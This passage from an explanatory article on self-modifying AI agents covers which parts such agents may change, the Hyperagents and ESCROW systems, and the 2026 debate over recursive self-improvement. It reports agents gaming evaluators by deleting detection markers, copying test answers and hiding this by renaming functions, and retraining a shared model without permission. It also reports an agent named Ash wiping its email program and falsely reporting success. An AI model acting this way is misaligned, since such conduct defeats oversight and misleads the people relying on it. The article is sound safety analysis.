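| Eurisko's H59 | Gamed evaluator | Yes, if it can edit the credits |
| Removal of the detection markers | Gamed evaluator | Yes, if it can delete the markers |
| Refunds in exchange for high ratings | Gamed evaluator | Yes, by counting which replies earn high ratings |
| Fewer refusals after changes to the model, memory or workflow | Unmeasured side effect | Yes, if the score ignores refusals |
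| Reuse of insecure tools | Unmeasured side effect | Only if it can write working tools |
| Replacement of the shared model | Unauthorised change, with unmeasured side effects | Unlikely without a capable agent |

Some cases have more than one cause. Removing the markers was also unauthorised, because the researchers had forbidden it. In PostTrainBench, training on test answers gamed the evaluator, and using a forbidden paid service was unauthorised. Selection by luck differs because the evaluator measures the right thing but with too few tasks.

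An optimiser can game an evaluator or cause a side effect without being intelligent, as long as its score omits something important and it has enough freedom to change the parts that affect that score. A blind search could delete the markers as easily as a language model could, though it would probably also produce many versions that didn't run. Being better at writing working edits therefore makes it easier to find ways to game the evaluator.

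Irregular's case did depend on capability, because the agent had to trace wrong answers to the shared model, prepare suitable training data, retrain the model and deploy it. Even capable models often failed to finish. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) found a similar dependence when models edited their weights directly, with smaller models making no edit or breaking themselves and only the largest one improving. A weak agent with access to its weights is therefore more likely to damage itself visibly, while a strong one may produce a working model with side effects that take longer to find.

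Greater capability may make an agent safer or less safe. Among the models that worked from misleading histories, GPT-5 consistently had the lowest rate of unsafe actions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest despite being a strong model. A capable agent may recognise that a patient with a gunshot wound needs an ambulance even when the ratings favour another response. It may also be better at hiding its cheating, like the agent in PostTrainBench that renamed the test functions it had copied.

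### What staged experiments can establish

Most of these experiments gave the agent a reason and the means to make a harmful change. Irregular's agent had a failing application, the weights and a way to deploy a new model. Many companies would not give a coding agent all three, and those that use a model through a provider's online service usually cannot. The experiment shows that an agent can retrain a shared model without being told to, but it can't show how often deployed agents would.

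Refusal tests also measure a safeguard rather than harm itself. A company's internal bug-fixing agent may never receive a request for malicious code, so a fall in its refusal rate from 99.4% to 54.4% might have no effect. The same fall would matter a great deal for an agent that is open to the public or reads messages from strangers.

On the other hand, short experiments can miss harm that deployed agents would cause. A study that stopped after 50 conversations would have found nothing wrong with the customer-service agent. The coding agent built its memory over three rounds, and the workflow search ran for 20 rounds. An agent in daily use for a year could change itself far more often and encounter many more events like the one unreasonable refund that earned a high rating.

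The percentages will also soon be out of date, because newer models may handle misleading memories better or exploit weak scores more skilfully. The causes are likely to last longer. H59 and the deleted markers appeared about 40 years apart in very different programs, but both exploited a score that the program could influence without doing the work.

*Agents of Chaos* reports 11 case studies from a less controlled test, in which researchers attacked live agents through impersonation, social pressure and other means. According to AI Productivity's *Researchers Guilt-Tripped AI Agents Into Deleting Their Own Files and Leaking Data*, 20 researchers spent two weeks trying to break six agents. One researcher asked an agent called Ash to delete a confidential email, but Ash had no tool for deleting emails. After repeated pressure, Ash wiped its own email program and reported that the job was done.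 The email was still on the server, and Ash had lost access to the inbox.

The researchers were trying to cause failures, so this case doesn't show how often they happen in ordinary use either. But the damage followed an impossible request from a person who kept insisting, with no benchmark score or search for improvements involved. Ash could have avoided it by reporting that it had no way to delete the email.

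## Which parts an agent should be allowed to change

Ash needed access to its email program to do its work, but not the power to wipe it. An operator can likewise let an agent change some parts of itself but not others. For each part, the operator has to weigh the likely gain against how well people can inspect a change, whether they can reverse it, and who else it affects.

| Part | Likely gain | Can people inspect a change? | Can they reverse it? | Who else it affects | Reasonable default |
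|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Small per note, but it adds up | Yes, until there are too many notes to read | Yes, by deleting the note | Usually only the agent's users | Allow, with regular tests of behaviour |
| Tools | Moderate | Yes, though flaws in code are easy to miss | The tool, but not what it has already done | Every agent that shares the tool | Allow in isolation, and test before sharing |
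| Harness | Large if the old one was weak | Yes, if edits are small | Yes, from a saved version | Users of every task the agent does | Allow on a copy, and approve before release |
| Weights | Can include new skills | Only through tests | Yes, from a saved copy | Every service that uses the model | People approve each retraining |
| Learning rule | Large if it speeds up later learning | Effects appear only later | The rule, but not what it has taught | Users of all later versions | Allow only in isolated research |
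| Evaluator | Useful if a test is faulty | Yes, but no independent score remains | Yes, but versions it chose remain | Everyone who relies on the score | The agent reports faults and people decide |
| Goal | None by the present goal, in most cases | Written goals, but not those in the weights | The changed agent may resist | Everyone its actions affect | People only |

A change that is easy to read can still be harmful. The rule that refunds earn high ratings would fit on one line, and a reviewer with thousands of notes to check could easily miss it. Checking an agent's memory therefore requires testing its behaviour as well as reading the notes.

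An agent may be the first to notice a faulty test or a badly chosen goal, so it should have a way to report one. But if it can also correct the test or goal, it will judge its later versions by a standard it wrote. The safety-improvement system in *ReSI* avoids this by checking every update against a fixed acceptance rule.

The harness is harder to classify, because it may contain the code that requests approval, limits spending and keeps the log. An agent allowed to edit the whole harness could delete all three. That code belongs in a separate program that the agent cannot edit.

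What an agent can access also has to match what it is permitted to change. Irregular's agent was told only to fix wrong answers, but it had access to the weights and training tools, and it retrained a shared model. Withholding the password to the server that stores the weights protects them better than an instruction to leave them alone.

### What Hyperagents could not edit

In Hyperagents, Zhang and colleagues let agents rewrite their prompts, tools, memory, error handling and order of steps, as well as the procedure that proposed later edits. The agents could not change the evaluator, the task data, the language model, the number of rounds or, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parent agents. Zhang and colleagues set these limits for safety, to prevent agents from gaming the evaluation, and to keep the runs comparable.

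The agents' code ran in containers with a restricted workspace, limits on time and computing power, and no general internet access. The researchers logged every prompt, tool call and edit, and kept the final test tasks out of the agents' reach. They acknowledge that hiding the final test doesn't stop agents from exploiting flaws in the tasks they practise on. A fixed evaluator can also have faults. In the paper-review task, agents learned to predict past decisions, so they would reproduce any bias in those decisions.

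In a preliminary trial, Zhang and colleagues let the newest agent rewrite the rule for choosing parents, which began as random choice. In every run, the agents soon adopted a version of a standard search method called upper confidence bound. It adds a bonus to an agent's score if that agent has had few children:

bonus = w × √(ln(N + 1)/(n + 1)),

where n is the agent's number of children, N is the total number of children and w is a weight. If N is 20, an agent with no children gets a bonus of 1.74w and one with eight gets 0.58w. Some runs also added code that tried more unfamiliar agents when progress stalled.

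The final score, averaged over paper review and robot rewards, was 0.428 with random choice, 0.491 with the rule the agents wrote and 0.532 with the researchers' own rule. None of these differences was statistically significant, so keeping the researchers' rule fixed did not measurably lower the score. However, the trial tested whether agents could replace a bad rule with a good one. To find out how much keeping the rule fixed limits performance, researchers would have to let agents start from the researchers' rule and try to improve it.

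Letting an agent control the choice of parents has a clearer risk than benefit. The agent could favour its own descendants regardless of their scores, much as Eurisko's rule H59 credited itself with other rules' discoveries.

### What the main limits cost

If an agent cannot edit its evaluator, it cannot raise its score by weakening the test, the way the Darwin Gödel Machine did with its markers. But mistakes in the evaluator then stay until a person fixes them, and the agent may outgrow the tasks. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the fixed tasks and evaluator may be why Hyperagents' scores levelled off within a few hundred rounds. People can replace the tasks, but then old and new scores are not comparable. Retesting just the ten best versions would cost $3,500 at the Darwin Gödel Machine's price of $350 for 60 tasks.

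Saved versions of a harness take little storage, while saved weights take more. The main drawback of restoring a saved version is that the agent also loses every useful change made since. Restoring also can't undo a sent email or an issued refund, so an agent that acts on the outside world needs limits on those actions too.

Small, separate edits let a reviewer see which change caused a result. Xu's limit on added lines serves a similar purpose. But some changes work only together. If an agent changes the format of its notes but not the code that reads them, or the code but not the format, the edit will fail. Testing ten edits one at a time takes ten tests, and testing every pair takes another 45.

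If an agent proposes 100 edits a day and each takes ten minutes to review, reviewing them all takes nearly 17 hours, or about two people's working days. Reviewers under that pressure may approve edits they don't understand. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) compares this with bail hearings, where a judge may rarely go against an opaque AI system that labels a defendant "high-risk". It would be harder still to challenge a superhuman system's argument that its successor is safe. Human approval is more likely to be a real check if people reserve it for a few parts of the agent and see test results that the agent did not produce.

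Testing in isolation keeps a bad version away from users and their files. For self-improving research agents, *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) goes further and recommends sandboxes with no web access and no way for the agent to acquire computing resources by itself. Isolation also makes the test less realistic. An agent that needs current information from the web can't do its normal work in such a sandbox, and a fault that only appears after dozens of conversations with real customers may not show up in the test.

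### Changing only the written instructions

Banks need to explain their decisions, so they have a strong reason to prefer changes that people can read. Shu, Dan and colleagues (2026) at BMO Financial Group built *ESCROW*, a system for maintaining an agent that audits the payslips, tax forms and other documents in mortgage applications. ESCROW leaves the language model unchanged and revises only the agent's skills, which are written procedures, each with a link to the policy it came from.

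Each round starts with cases the agent should handle correctly, many of them drawn from reviewers' corrections. Several copies of a language model each read a different batch of cases and suggest which skills to change. The system drops any edit that too few of them suggest, rewrites the remaining skills and tests the new set. The set must then pass this rule for every category of case c:

PR_c(new) ≥ (1 − ε) × PR_c(start),

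where PR_c is the share of cases passed and ε, normally 5%, is the largest loss allowed. An agent that passed 80% of unusual cases at the start of a round must still pass at least 76%, however much it improves on routine ones. Among the sets that pass, the system keeps those that offer the best trade-offs between accuracy and cost.

ESCROW always compares against the start of the round, so small losses cannot add up within a round. They could still add up across rounds, since each round has a new starting point. ESCROW therefore keeps a pool of cases it has already solved and retests a sample of them.

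| Skills | Cases passed |
|---|---|
| Written from the policies by a language model | 23.3% |
| The same skills, edited by experts | 60.0% |
| Revised by AutoSkill, an earlier method | 71.0% |
| Revised by ESCROW | 80.0% |

These results come from 210 cases that the system had not used for its revisions. A case counts as passed if any of three attempts succeeds, so the figures overstate how often a single audit would be right. ESCROW also came first when each case got only one attempt.

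Over four rounds of revisions, the pass rate on earlier cases fell from 85.7% to 70% without the pool of solved cases, but stayed near 84% with it.

The evidence for the 5% rule is weaker. In a smaller experiment, it rejected four of nine new sets, each of which had done better on accuracy and cost combined than a set already in use as a starting point. That experiment had only about 13 cases per category to learn from, so losing one case could break the limit, and chance may explain some of the rejections. The final pass rate was 76.2% with the 5% limit, 74.8% when no loss was allowed and 74.3% with no limit, so the 5% limit led by three or four cases out of 210.

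Shu and colleagues say the cost of testing is the main bottleneck. One candidate set cost $1.20 per run, so three runs on each of 210 cases would cost about $750. They also describe each change as a readable edit that a compliance officer can approve. But the system can put new skills into use automatically, so a company that wants human approval has to add that step itself.

ESCROW's restriction suits a job with written rules and known categories. It would work less well for research, because nobody can list in advance the categories in which a discovery must not make the agent perform worse. The restriction also leaves in place any weakness in the model that better instructions can't fix.

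### Whether to build such systems

Setting permissions for individual parts presupposes that someone should build a self-modifying agent at all. Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues argue for doing so under safeguards. They think such systems could make science accelerate by itself instead of moving at a human pace, so that society gets its benefits much earlier. They see safety not only in terms of absolute guarantees but largely as a balance between those benefits and how much people are willing to trust the systems. They also hope to let future systems edit more of themselves, including how they are evaluated and eventually their hardware. They concede that such systems could change faster than people can audit them, and that today's safeguards may stop being feasible.

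In an essay quoted by Willison (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models is the need for defences against other AI. He adds that this must not become "an excuse for recklessness".

Others want recursive self-improvement limited until research has made it safe. *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026) asks countries to press companies to impose such limits immediately. Brakel, policy director at the non-profit Future of Life Institute, attributes the same demand to Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief. The institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, goes further and calls building recursively self-improving systems "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity", according to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that an AI would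 not correct its own flawed goal also supports waiting, because a mistake made at the start could survive every later improvement.

A third position permits self-modification as long as people can still correct the agent. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues describe what this would require in their definition of corrigibility. Wang, Dorchen and Jin add teachability, which requires the agent to keep learning from corrections. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) makes any decision to proceed depend on preserving human control and on "informed democratic choices".

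Turning this into a list of conditions is hard. In October 2026, at an event run by the safety non-profit FAR.AI, Conitzer joined a working group that tried to specify when recursive self-improvement should go ahead. One person declined to take part because he could not imagine any reasonable list. The others filled a spreadsheet with conditions, from fixing weaknesses in cybersecurity to deeply understanding how to align more advanced systems.

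### The disagreements behind these positions

Conitzer thinks the group's conditions differed so much because its members expected different outcomes. The process might fizzle out. If it took off, it might produce a much stronger version of today's AI, still working mainly through computers. The AI might instead act in the physical world, running robot factories, but reason in ways people could follow. Or it might understand the world in terms people could not grasp.

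The case for allowing self-modification under human correction depends heavily on whether people will understand the modified system well enough to correct it usefully. If they can't, Conitzer suggests, asking for their approval would be like asking a dog whether the family should move to Japan or Turkey. Conitzer doesn't know how anyone would show which outcome to expect, and wants a clearer way of thinking about the question before anyone proceeds.

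The evidence doesn't settle how far self-improvement will go. Scores in Hyperagents levelled off, but the language model was frozen, so the experiment provides little evidence about systems that can build new models. The computer scientist John Thickstun told the Associated Press that earlier attempts to have models improve AI systems brought minor gains and no big creative leaps. Aguirre replied that companies are now much closer to such leaps.

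People also disagree about whether AI can do safety research. OpenAI argues that an automated researcher could work on alignment as well as on capabilities. Conitzer welcomes AI's help but calls fully automated alignment research a contradiction, because building the system that takes over would be the last alignment work people did. If they got it wrong, they would have no chance to fix it. This is a strong objection to automating all of the research, but a weaker one while people still check the results and can stop the system.

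People also disagree about whether one developer's restraint would achieve anything. At the FAR.AI event, some called the situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if nobody started the process but each party gains by starting it. Others rejected the comparison. Which side is right depends on how dangerous the process is to whoever starts it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company gets 10 if nobody starts, 15 if it alone starts and there is no catastrophe, and −100 if there is one. If p is the chance of catastrophe, the expected value of starting alone is 15(1 − p) − 100p = 15 − 115p, which is more than 10 only if p is below about 4%. A company that thinks the risk is higher would rather hold back as long as its rivals do, so it needs assurance that they will hold back more than it needs the threat of a penalty. A company that thinks the risk is 1% has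 a reason to start even if everyone else has stopped.

### What laboratories and governments said in 2026

Most public statements in 2026 were about AI systems that help build their successors, rather than agents that edit their own code while doing a task. Both raise the question of which decisions should be left to people.

OpenAI announced in September that it had an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People at the company still set research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. OpenAI added that the benefits of automated research do not necessarily mean it should pursue rapid recursive self-improvement. *An Alien Mind* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on Pachocki's essay, summarises the essay's position as a promise that OpenAI will hold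 back further scaling on its own if needed, and a warning that international coordination is also necessary.

Anthropic reported the same month that Claude leads 26% of its model research and development. According to ABC News, "leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level request under human supervision. Elon Musk was less cautious about xAI's Grok models, saying in March that people were "gradually getting less and less in the loop".

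Anthropic has also proposed limits. According to Stokel-Walker (2026) in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*, in June the company wanted laboratories, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models began building their successors. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a waiting period. According to Parekh (2026) in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve the next one, and Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

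A 14-day wait would allow at most 26 generations of models a year, even if building each one took no time, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would allow at most four to six. Either wait helps only if people use the time to test the model and can stop it if the results are bad. The rule doesn't appear to cover an agent that rewrites its own harness after the wait ends.

AI company employees and outside groups both called for external control. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. They said that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. During the UN General Assembly in September, three civil-society groups used AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) to urge governments to limit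 recursive self-improvement. In November, the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) criticised Anthropic, which had proposed some of the most specific limits.

Governments were less specific. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which 22 leaders and ministers signed in September, states that AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control, but it doesn't mention self-improvement. It calls for mandatory testing before deployment, independent evaluation and a possible international institution to set standards and verify compliance. Neither the United States nor China is among the original signatories.

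Testing before deployment leaves two gaps. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that laboratories use their newest models internally before releasing them, so rules that start at public release do not cover automated research inside the laboratories. A self-modifying agent creates the second gap after release, because the version people use in December may differ from the one an evaluator tested in June. A rule for such agents would have to require new tests after certain changes, such as any retraining of the weights.

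Any rule would also need to define "recursive self-improvement". In June, Anthropic used the term only for the fully autonomous development of a successor. Amodei has since used it for AI's growing ability to help build the next generation, and said that "it is starting to happen across the industry, including at Anthropic". A legal limit based on the first definition might not yet apply to anyone, while one based on the second would already apply to much of the industry.
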